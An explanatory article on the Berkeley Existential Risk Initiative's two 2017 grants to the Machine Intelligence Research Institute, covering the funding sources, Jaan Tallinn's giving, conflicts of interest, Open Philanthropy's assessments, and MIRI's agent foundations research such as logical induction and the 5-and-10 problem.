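# BERI's 2017 grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

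## BERI, MIRI and Jaan Tallinn before the first grant

In 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new American charity, made two grants of $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the mathematics of AI safety. BERI announced one grant on 25 September and made the other in December, during MIRI's year-end fundraiser, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which relies mostly on BERI's own posts. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money from Skype, funded BERI's programme of grants to organisations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which took over much of that giving in 2019.

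BERI, MIRI and Tallinn shared a concern with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. They worried most about AI, especially AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. But in early 2017 it was not obvious that BERI would fund MIRI, because Tallinn already knew MIRI well and had given to it directly, and BERI had set itself up to do something else.

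### BERI

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had earlier worked at MIRI, founded BERI, which became a legal entity in February 2017. He was its unpaid executive director while working full-time in AI safety research, and wanted to give it at most one day a week. The rest of the staff was a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors.

Many researchers on existential risk work at universities, which can take a long time to hire someone for a short job, whereas BERI could do it in days. BERI gave some small examples in its 2017 funding proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside working hours, when university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a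 web developer, which freed a student from looking after the group's website. The people BERI hoped to hire next included a machine learning engineer, an illustrator and somebody to typeset papers.

BERI's proposal barely mentions grantmaking. BERI describes its help as "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support", and mentions financial support only once more, in a passage on what it might do with extra money. The possibilities include grants to sponsor visiting researchers and funding for workshops, courses and conferences, listed in the same sentence as office snacks and help with booking travel. These are very different from a six-figure gift to another charity. BERI expected to support "several major AI Safety research organizations" over the following year, and named CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford but did not mention MIRI.

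BERI budgeted $162,490 for core operations over a year and a half and $241,400 for contractors for CHAI. It also asked for a possible further $245,810 to give contractors more work. At the time it had about $50,000 available, half the amount of either later grant to MIRI. The $50,000 consisted of about $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan that BERI had to repay within the year.

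BERI's early income came from funders who liked the original plan. Critch had asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, for $50,000. The fund paid $14,838.02 on 21 March 2017, which was all the money it had, and the EA Giving Group and a private donor-advised fund (an account that a donor sets aside for charity) covered the rest. The fund's small grant was based more on confidence in Critch than on an assessment of BERI, which barely existed yet. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) briefly gives the manager's reasons: the basic idea made sense, the manager knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and the project's helpfulness could be checked in a year or two. The manager had not looked closely at whether someone else would have paid.

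In July Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, exactly the sum of the core budget and the CHAI budget. Open Philanthropy thought academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, and it valued BERI to the extent that BERI could supply that help to CHAI. The grant was meant for contractors and core staff, so it probably was not the source of the $100,000 that BERI promised MIRI two months later. MIRI was also a poor fit for the service BERI had designed, because it was an independent nonprofit with no university bureaucracy to get around.

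### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI was much older than BERI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first, its stated purpose was to build a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It spent most of its first twelve years on what its staff called movement-building, mainly through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and a discussion site, Less Wrong. In MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge*, a fundraising appeal, the staff said they had done this "well enough to pivot to research". Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just bought the Summit. The institute took its present name in January 2013 and announced in April that it would do less outreach and more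 mathematics. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015 and kept that focus.

For a long time MIRI relied on gifts from individuals, and in early 2011 it told its supporters that it depended entirely on them. The largest early backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who matched $100,000 of other people's donations in the winter of 2005–06. He remained an important funder until 2015, later through the Thiel Foundation, which gave $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. MIRI also received some large gifts in cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, gave roughly $500,000 in its currency, XRP, which CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* called MIRI's largest single contribution up to then. MIRI also ran public appeals, and was still running one in December 2017.

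By then, donors were mostly paying for a research agenda that MIRI called agent foundations, the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making by agents that are part of the world they act in. Unlike a chess program, which is not part of the board it analyses, an AI system acting in the real world runs on hardware that its own actions can affect. It may have to predict its own future conclusions or what another copy of its program will do, and it never has enough computing time to think everything through. Standard theories of rational choice leave most of this out. MIRI's stated mission, which EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes, was to develop "formal tools" for designing general-purpose AI cleanly and analysing it, in the hope of making such systems safer once people built them.

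One gap in the standard theories is uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain of a set of axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person or computer has it. A mathematician can reasonably think that a conjecture is probably true, but the usual rules don't help determine how confident to be. A program that reasons about its own code has the same problem, because the code's output is a mathematical fact that the program has not yet worked out.

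Logical induction, MIRI's best-known result of 2016, addresses this gap. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for improving those probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% on a certain day must be willing to buy or sell its shares for 50 cents that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader with limited computing power and a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits from those prices. Limited computing power here means that the trader's strategy runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than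 a fixed power of the size of the problem. Suppose the shares are in claims that particular far-off digits of pi are 7, and the reasoner always prices them at 50 cents. If the digits behave as though they were random, about one claim in ten is true. A trader could keep selling shares at 50 cents and pay out $1 on only about a tenth of them, so its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor cannot keep making that mistake, so its prices for digits it has no time to compute must settle at around 10 cents.

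The researchers derived a number of other good properties from this one condition. For instance, a logical inductor recognises patterns among mathematical truths faster than it can prove them, and it comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning. The original paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), compares it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out, and explicitly not with the efficient algorithms that engineers use. Unlike Solomonoff's method, a logical inductor can be computed. But the paper presents it as a "first step" towards a theory of agents that reason about themselves, and this theoretical work is still some distance from producing a safer AI system.

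### Tallinn's giving

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics and spent about a decade making computer games. He then worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and on Skype, and sold his Skype shares to eBay in September 2005, two years after Skype's launch, as he told the online magazine Edge. He later invested in the AI company DeepMind and served as a director.

Tallinn came to MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a late 2018 profile in Popular Science, reports that he found one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to collect the rest and spent most of a year reading them. The two men met at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a $5,000 cheque. He seems to have tested Yudkowsky's argument before giving much more. Institute staff told GiveWell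 (2011), a charity evaluator, that he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one.

Larger gifts followed. In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a software startup, offered to match donations up to $125,000. Other donors gave the full amount, bringing the total to $250,000. Tallinn, who is Estonian, told MIRI at the time that he supported a group in California because he had found no organisation on his "side of the planet" that took the challenge as seriously, so it was "worth following them across 10 time zones". In the summer of 2012 he was one of four donors who backed a $150,000 matching fund, according to MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012).

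In May 2011 Tallinn told GiveWell that his knowledge of MIRI's research was limited. He thought the institute's most important contribution "by far" was to have pointed out the problem in the first place. These gifts were therefore not a judgment of MIRI's mathematics, most of which did not exist yet.

It is hard to establish how much Tallinn had given by the start of 2017. Popular Science reported that he had given more than $600,000 after that first cheque, but that total runs to late 2018 and may include money that went through BERI. MIRI's list of contributors credits him with $1,631,447 up to April 2026, including matching funds. The gifts firmly dated before 2017 are the $5,000 and his contributions, of unknown size, to the two matching funds.

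Tallinn did not need an American charity to reach MIRI, but he says he turned to one because of the scale of his giving. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the transcript of a conversation at an effective altruism conference, he describes giving seed money to promising people and increasing it if they stayed and became productive. Over about ten years this had grown to between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. In 2017 he decided to give much more. His half-joking reason was that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case there was no point in dying rich. He approached BERI for help, to see how they could "institutionalize" him. Critch joked that BERI existed to assist institutions and that Tallinn qualified because he was like one.

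Seen this way, BERI's grantmaking looks more like another administrative service, with a donor as the client, than a break with its original plan. A donor abroad might want such a service so that he can make one large transfer, as Tallinn did that December with a gift of about $5 million, and leave the separate payments and their paperwork to people who live near the recipients. Tax is another common motive, but Tallinn did not mention it in that conversation.

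A pass-through grant is one that a charity makes with money a donor gave it for that purpose. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn and BERI separately among the institute's largest contributors, so Tallinn's entry alone understates what he has paid for.

General support, a term that recurs in BERI's grant records, is money that the recipient may spend on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI, by contrast, was for work with CHAI, so a funder could later ask what the contractors had done there. General support is mixed with the recipient's other funds, so nobody can say which salaries or research it paid for. The funder and recipient may still have an understanding about what the money is for. In January 2018, for example, BERI gave $800,000 in general support to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that had grown out of MIRI, to help it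 buy a permanent venue.

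## The two grants of 2017 and where the money came from

In March 2017 BERI was still trying to raise $50,000 for itself. About six months later, on 25 September, it announced a grants programme and the programme's first two grants, $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI and other powerful technologies. The date and the amounts come from Timelines, which cites BERI's announcement.

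In October, BERI gave FLI another $50,000, and in November it approved $20,000 for a scientific association's conference on AI, ethics and society. In December it gave $100,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality and a second $100,000 to MIRI. The six grants total $470,000, and MIRI received the largest share, $200,000. Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which summarises BERI's tax returns, lists total spending of $668,662 for 2017. The remaining amount, about $199,000, is plausible for BERI's small staff and other expenses, so Timelines probably omits no large grants.

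### The December fundraiser

The December grant is better documented than the September one because MIRI reported it too. When MIRI announced the result of its year-end fundraiser in January 2018, it listed $100,000 from the "Berkeley Existential Risk Institute" among December's big donations. "Institute" should have been "Initiative", and the name is correct in MIRI's January newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted. The newsletter also gives the number of donors as 341, while the announcement gives 358, possibly because MIRI was still processing some December donations in January.

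The fundraiser raised $2,504,625, so BERI's share was about 4%. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970, and Christian Calderon gave $367,575. Three poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, added $300,000 by matching other people's gifts. BERI was the next largest donor that MIRI named. Without BERI, MIRI would still have raised almost twice its highest target of $1.25 million.

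The September grant was also small compared with MIRI's other income. MIRI received an Ethereum donation worth $1.01 million in May and $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy in October, each at least ten times the size of BERI's grant.

### Was it Tallinn's money?

There is good evidence that Tallinn paid for BERI's grants programme in general. In a 2019 notice, BERI described its grants to charities as coming "from the donations of philanthropist Jaan Tallinn", which matches the Survival and Flourishing Fund's account. Griffes (2019) quoted the notice on the Effective Altruism Forum in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*.

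Tallinn's only dated gift to BERI in 2017 was about $5 million, which Timelines places in December. That was too late to pay for the September grant, unless BERI waited more than two months to send MIRI the money.

Between September and November, BERI committed $270,000 to MIRI, FLI and the conference. Its start-up donations came to only about $50,000, and the grant from Open Philanthropy was meant for other work, so BERI must have had other money, or at least a firm promise of it.

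BERI's tax return shows revenue of $8,278,780 for 2017, according to Civic Intelligence. Tallinn's December gift, the Open Philanthropy grant and the start-up donations account for about $5.45 million of this. BERI also received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each in December, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation. That leaves about $2.6 million for which BERI has not published both a donor's name and a date. American charities can leave donors' names out of the public copies of their tax returns. BERI publishes a list of donors but, according to its *Transparency* page, names only those who have given explicit permission and combines the rest into a yearly total.

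Tallinn probably gave at least part of the $2.6 million. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts his total giving to BERI at more than $7 million by July 2022, so about $2 million must have arrived outside December 2017. The figure looks reliable, since the EA Forum user who entered it was called "sawyer" and Sawyer Bernath had run BERI since 2020. An early gift of $2 million would fit the gap in the 2017 revenue well, but the money could also have come later. BERI took in about $1.7 million in 2018 and $0.9 million in 2019, and Tallinn is known to have sponsored its grants to individuals, including a competition in the autumn of 2018.

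The choice of recipients is consistent with the money having come from Tallinn, but BERI might have picked much the same charities with anyone's money. Tallinn had supported MIRI for years and was a co-founder of FLI, as MIRI mentions in its list of major donors, so both would have been natural places to start if he had asked BERI to distribute his money. They were also natural choices for Critch, who had worked at MIRI and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which received its own grant in December.

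So Tallinn probably paid for the September grant, but this is not established. The evidence that he paid for the December grant is stronger, though also incomplete. Timelines gives only the month for both Tallinn's gift and the grant to MIRI, so the grant may have come first. The two unrestricted gifts would also have been exactly enough to cover BERI's December grants to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. Still, Tallinn gave his $5 million specifically for the grants programme, and BERI had little reason to spend its scarce unrestricted money on something he was willing to fund.

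If Tallinn funded both grants, they added about a third to what he had given MIRI directly. A donations table that riceissa (2018) posted with *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* lists $604,500 from Tallinn to MIRI and, on a separate line, $200,000 from BERI. The figure of "more than $600,000" that Popular Science published later that year therefore probably left out the money that went through BERI.

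### Later grants, and a check on the total

BERI finished 2017 with net assets of $7,610,118, a lot of money for such a small charity. In October, Critch had published a post about ethics and oversight as BERI grew. It drew on essays from his personal blog about "deserving trust", by which he meant acting in a way that merits people's trust whether or not it helps one's reputation.

In January 2018, a separate legal entity called the BERI Support Fund was created to provide more oversight of the grantmaking. It is unclear how the fund was supposed to do this, and the Timelines entry marks the question with a bracketed "how?". BERI later discontinued the fund. Nothing connects it with the grants to MIRI, two of which BERI had made before the fund was created.

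BERI's next grant to MIRI, announced in 2019, was $600,000, three times as much as the first two together. MIRI announced it alongside a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy. MIRI expected BERI to give another $600,000 in early 2020 and included that in its estimate of its reserves. But the grant that MIRI (2020) announced on 27 April was for $300,000, so MIRI told supporters to lower the estimate by $300,000. The shortfall cannot have hurt MIRI much, because in the same post it announced $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant up to then.

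| BERI's grants to MIRI | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | $100,000 | Timelines |
| December 2017 | $100,000 | MIRI |
| 2019 | $600,000 | MIRI |
| April 2020 | $300,000 | MIRI |
| Sum of the four | $1,100,000 | |
| Total on MIRI's contributor list, April 2026 | $1,101,000 | MIRI |

The near match is useful mainly as evidence for the September grant. MIRI's own posts cover the other three grants, which total exactly $1,000,000. Its contributor list shows $101,000 more than that, and a grant of $100,000 would account for nearly all of the difference. This gives the amount some support from the recipient, but the date still depends on Timelines.

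The remaining $1,000 may be a small later payment. MIRI's November 2021 list already gave BERI's total as $1,101,000. The April 2026 list includes BERI among the recent contributors, defined as donors who gave at least $500 in the past five years. If MIRI applied that rule strictly, BERI must have given it at least $500 between the spring and November of 2021.

### The handover to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

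BERI had already decided to stop distributing Tallinn's money to charities when it made the 2020 grant. In a notice that Griffes quoted in August 2019, BERI said it would hand this work to one or more other teams. Critch was to oversee the change and would probably continue advising on Tallinn's grants. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers. The notice did not cover grants to individuals, which BERI planned to keep making as part of its collaborations.

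Griffes soon added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had taken on some of the grants to organisations. SFF's records show that it started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's programme. If BERI paid out both that sum and MIRI's $600,000 in 2019, they made up about three-quarters of the $3.5 million it spent that year.

BERI received Tallinn's money and then made grants in its own name. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", instead collects applications for a changing group of assessors to evaluate, and their recommendations help donors decide where to give. The donors' priorities guide the assessors, who can also support applications that fall outside them. SFF's public list of grants has a column for the source of the money, so readers can look up who funded a particular grant, whereas tracing the money behind BERI's 2017 grants takes investigation.

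On 30 April 2026 MIRI's list had $3,372,000 from SFF, $1,631,447 from Tallinn and $1,101,000 from BERI. The combined $6.1 million or so should not all be attributed to Tallinn, because the listed totals can include matching funds and SFF has other donors. Many of the grants in SFF's 2026 round drew on money from both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The division between SFF and Tallinn on MIRI's list may partly reflect how MIRI recorded the grants. SFF did not appear on the November 2021 list, although it had been recommending grants for two years. Tallinn's total on that list was $1,085,447. Either SFF had not yet supported MIRI, or MIRI had listed the grants SFF recommended under the name of the donor who paid for them.

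## Why fund MIRI in 2017, and the doubts

No known statement by BERI, Critch or Tallinn explains either grant. Timelines gives only the recipients and amounts for September, and MIRI's report of the December gift gives only the amount. BERI did write a little about how it made decisions in general.

In its funding proposal, BERI (2017) described its mission as improving civilisation's long-term prospects "for survival and flourishing". For the time being it was supporting only people who worked on AI safety, because its leaders had experience in that area. MIRI fit this focus, but so did several other groups, so it does little to explain why BERI chose MIRI.

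Before BERI took on a task, Critch consulted its advisers and vetted the task for its impact and "replaceability", which presumably meant whether someone else would do it if BERI did not. BERI planned to record why it accepted or refused each request, but to share those reasons only with its funders, in confidence. It wrote these rules for services such as web development. If it treated grants the same way, Tallinn may have seen a written case for MIRI that the public has not.

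### Critch's ties to MIRI

Critch probably had a large part in the decision. In a 2019 notice quoted in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, BERI called him "instrumental" in making the grants Tallinn funded, though it did not discuss MIRI in particular.

He knew MIRI from working there. He joined as a research fellow in 2015, after a job as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, and co-wrote *Logical Induction* with four others.

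It is less clear when he left. *Andrew J. Critch Resume* (2016) lists his time at MIRI as 2015–2016, but it is dated February 2016, so the second year may only show when he wrote it. A MIRI newsletter apparently from early 2017, reposted by the Future of Life Institute, still calls him a MIRI research fellow and reports that he had begun a two-year stint at CHAI. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) describes him as "previously on leave from MIRI" to help launch CHAI and BERI. He had just become CHAI's first research scientist, and was expected to keep advising MIRI's team. So Critch was apparently on leave from MIRI, and had not resigned, when BERI made both grants.

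This was a conflict of interest. It is not known whether Critch stepped back from the decision on MIRI, or whether MIRI paid him during his leave. But outsiders found MIRI's work very hard to judge, and Critch had information they lacked because he had done some of that work himself.

Critch's post on ethics and oversight came out on 19 October, between the two grants. The first of the two essays behind it uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, to explain what it means to deserve trust. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds a small sum, and the other holds a fortune only if the predictor expected the player to leave the small sum behind. The predictor has already acted, so the player seems to lose nothing by taking both boxes, yet players who reason that way usually find the second box empty. Critch also used a version with transparent boxes, where the player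 can see the fortune before choosing.

People also extend trust in advance, based on a guess about how someone will behave, and the recipient can then abuse it. In the second essay, Critch wanted to know that he and his colleagues were "deserving of the implicit trust of the societies and institutions" that had already given them influence. This standard concerns character more than procedure, and Timelines' summary of the October post mentions no rule about grants to organisations with ties to BERI's staff.

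### Open Philanthropy's doubts

Open Philanthropy published the fullest assessment of MIRI that autumn, and in October it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. There is no evidence that BERI had the same reasons for its grants.

A year earlier Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers and results, all on agent foundations. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics, and one with programs that reason about computations like their own. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the work, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare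 impressions.

They mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on a computer system that produces proofs about its own logic. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It also tentatively thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

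The review was an imperfect test of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what another hire might add. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not its research had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against its research, but outside experts also could not easily confirm good work, and a donor would have to rely heavily on trust.

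Open Philanthropy had concerns beyond MIRI's mathematics. MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and only one recent hire, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

Open Philanthropy gave money anyway because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI had been writing about alignment in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had helped other researchers get started. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose $500,000 partly for the signal it would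 send.

The 2017 grant came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the top of that range. The main reason for the change, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. It had not previously found anyone like that who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

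One enthusiastic review is weak evidence against a panel's judgment, especially as Open Philanthropy did not report how many comparable researchers it had asked. A funder that asks enough researchers will probably find one who is enthusiastic. However, the new review assessed MIRI's strongest result, which none of the outside academics had assessed in 2016.

Even after the review, the balance of its advisers' opinions left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. A funder can support research it expects to fail if success would matter enough and nobody else is trying the same thing. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone.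 It gave weight to MIRI's history in the field and to the values the two organisations shared.

BERI announced its September grant before any of this, when Open Philanthropy's published view of MIRI was still the sceptical one from 2016.

The people making these judgments were also closely connected, so their support shouldn't be counted as several independent endorsements of MIRI. Nick Beckstead investigated both of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. He also managed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had backed BERI that spring because he believed in Critch. Critch had co-written the result that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more.

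### What individual donors heard

Beckstead and Dewey also suggested charities to individual donors at the end of 2017. Dewey included MIRI but only pointed readers to what Open Philanthropy had already written. Beckstead mainly advised people to let someone better informed choose for them, or to enter a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. After that he suggested the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI. Both impressed him more than they had a year earlier, but he no longer preferred MIRI, because the two now differed less in their room for more funding. Open Philanthropy cautioned that such suggestions were "reasonably strong options" and not outright recommendations. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) nevertheless listed Dewey and Beckstead among those who had recommended MIRI.

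An individual donor who reviewed the year's AI safety research that December was similarly torn. Based on published papers alone, 2017 seemed a weaker year for MIRI than 2016, and several papers mainly explained older ideas more clearly. MIRI pointed to results it had posted on its own research forum, but the donor preferred to wait for finished papers and worried that outsiders would find MIRI increasingly hard to assess. The donor also regretted that MIRI had lost Taylor, the one researcher there whose machine learning experience Open Philanthropy had singled out.

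Even so, the donor gave a significant sum to MIRI, as a long shot that nobody else was likely to fund. The donor disclosed having once been a summer fellow at MIRI and having friends there. The donor also gave a significant sum to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had spent only about $117,000 that year.

### MIRI's case for more money

In an appeal published on 1 December, MIRI (2017) said it wanted to hire about ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers who could try out ideas in code while the agent foundations work continued. It expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. The 2017 figure was below the $2.1–2.5 million MIRI had predicted in April, because more researchers had left than it expected.

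In the appeal, MIRI also explained how its research might matter. It expected somebody to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. If the first AGI systems were safe enough to carry out a few limited scientific and engineering tasks, they might help end the period of greatest danger. MIRI thought developers would need to understand how such a system divided up and solved problems, so they would have to choose a design that allowed this from the start. It hoped to help them choose by clearing up basic confusions about reasoning and decision-making.

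Much depends on whether developers would have that choice. If they scaled up deep learning, they might get capable systems that nobody understood in this way, and Open Philanthropy's advisers expected agent foundations to be of little use in a similar case. MIRI thought the problem had to be addressed in advance, because it expected that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe afterwards without years of delay.

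MIRI set three fundraising targets, aiming to enter 2019 with enough reserves to last a year and a half at its planned rate of spending. Earlier appeals had aimed for one year.

| Target | What MIRI expected it to allow |
|---|---|
| $625,000 | Planned hiring in 2018, but probably a halt or slowdown in 2019 |
| $850,000 | The full two-year plan |
| $1,250,000 | Hiring about twice as fast, or higher salaries |

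A rough calculation shows where the middle target came from. With its existing reserves and the next payment from Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected to enter 2019 with about nine months of runway, so it was nine months short. At $3.5 million a year, nine months cost about $2.6 million. MIRI assumed that the current fundraiser would bring in a third of its donations up to the start of 2019. A third of $2.6 million is about $875,000, close to the actual target.

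### What another $100,000 was worth

The fundraiser would have far exceeded its highest target even without BERI's December gift. At the spending rate planned for 2018, $100,000 would fund MIRI for 13 days. MIRI had ideas for using much more money, such as paid trial periods for applicants and wider recruiting, but it linked these to a tenfold increase in funding. Below that level, it thought the value of extra money depended mainly on how many researchers it could add, and a year later it had added only two.

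In the appeal, MIRI acknowledged that it was in an unusually comfortable position and that this might be "a better year than usual" for long-time supporters to consider other projects. But it added that it did not know of anywhere better to put additional money, and that the result of the fundraiser would probably affect its growth. A charity is not the most neutral judge of this, but MIRI did not have to mention giving elsewhere at all.

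It also wrote this before it knew how well the fundraiser would go. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the largest gift, from Vitalik Buterin, arrived near the end of the month. BERI's gift has no exact date, so BERI may have committed the money while the higher targets were still in doubt. The grant also did little to limit BERI's other giving, since BERI ended the year with plenty of money and could have funded another charity as well.

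The September grant is more likely to have mattered. By then MIRI had received the $1.01 million Ethereum donation, which came in May, but not Open Philanthropy's larger grant or the December gifts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had written only that there was "a strong chance" it would renew its $500,000 grant, and it later gave more than MIRI could safely have counted on.

By its December appeal, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million in 2017. Without Open Philanthropy's first payment of $1.25 million, the total would have been about $1.9 million, almost exactly what MIRI expected to spend that year. Without the May windfall as well, it would have been about $900,000, and BERI's September grant made up about a ninth of that if it had arrived by then. MIRI had held about $2.5 million in reserve in 2016, more than a year's spending, so it was not in danger of closing. The September grant probably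 made it a little safer for MIRI to plan its growth.

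## What MIRI did with its money from 2017 onward

MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, more than the $1.9 million it had estimated that December. BERI's two grants came to about 9.5% of what it spent, or roughly five weeks of work. Both were general support, so one can only look at what the whole budget paid for.

The spending figure comes from MIRI's review of 2017, which also lists $200,000 in grants from BERI among that year's income. That listing is better evidence for the September grant than the calculation from MIRI's contributor list, because it gives the year, though not the month.

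### Hires and events in 2017

MIRI's new research staff included Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on agent foundations, and two engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. Tarleton had been lead architect at a search startup. MIRI also ran trials in which software engineers spent the summer training for research work, and hired one of them.

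MIRI held three research workshops, one on agent foundations, one on Paul Christiano's approach to alignment, and one on Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems, an agenda closer to the AI that companies were building. It also ran a summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality. The programme received 50 applications for 20 places.

The machine learning agenda did badly. The researchers working on it moved to other projects during the year, and MIRI reduced its own effort because it found the agenda's problems less tractable than its other research problems. This left MIRI relying more on agent foundations, which Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted would be useful for deep learning.

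### The four lines of agent foundations

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, who led this research, divided it into four lines. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces them by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, so it can alter her.

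In this setting, decision theory is the study of what it means for Emmy to choose the best action when her choice is just another fact about the world. Work on world-models, which includes logical induction, concerns how she can reason about a world too large to model accurately in her head. MIRI called this work "naturalized world-models" in 2017 and "embedded world-models" from late 2018.

Robust delegation is about handing a task to something more intelligent. Emmy may want to build a successor, or improve herself, without losing her original goals, and people building an advanced AI face much the same problem. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within a single agent. If Emmy creates a part of herself whose only goal is to make money, it may propose plans that look profitable but ruin what she wanted the money for. She might also create such a part by accident, while searching for anything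 that solves her problem.

### Choosing between $5 and $10

Demski and Garrabrant's main example from decision theory is a choice that looks too easy to get wrong. A program designed to get as much money as possible can take $5 or $10, and it gets the amount it takes. It has its own source code and a description of these rules. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

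Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". One would expect the program to find no proof of P, but if a proof existed, the program would find it, given enough time, and take the $5. P would then be true. The first half would hold because the program took $5 and got $5. The second half would hold because the program did not take the $10, and in standard logic an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true.

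The program can follow this reasoning too, because it knows its own code. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, any P for which one can prove this is itself provable. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

So P has a proof. If the program searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. More search time doesn't help, since a program that stopped early would have taken the $10.

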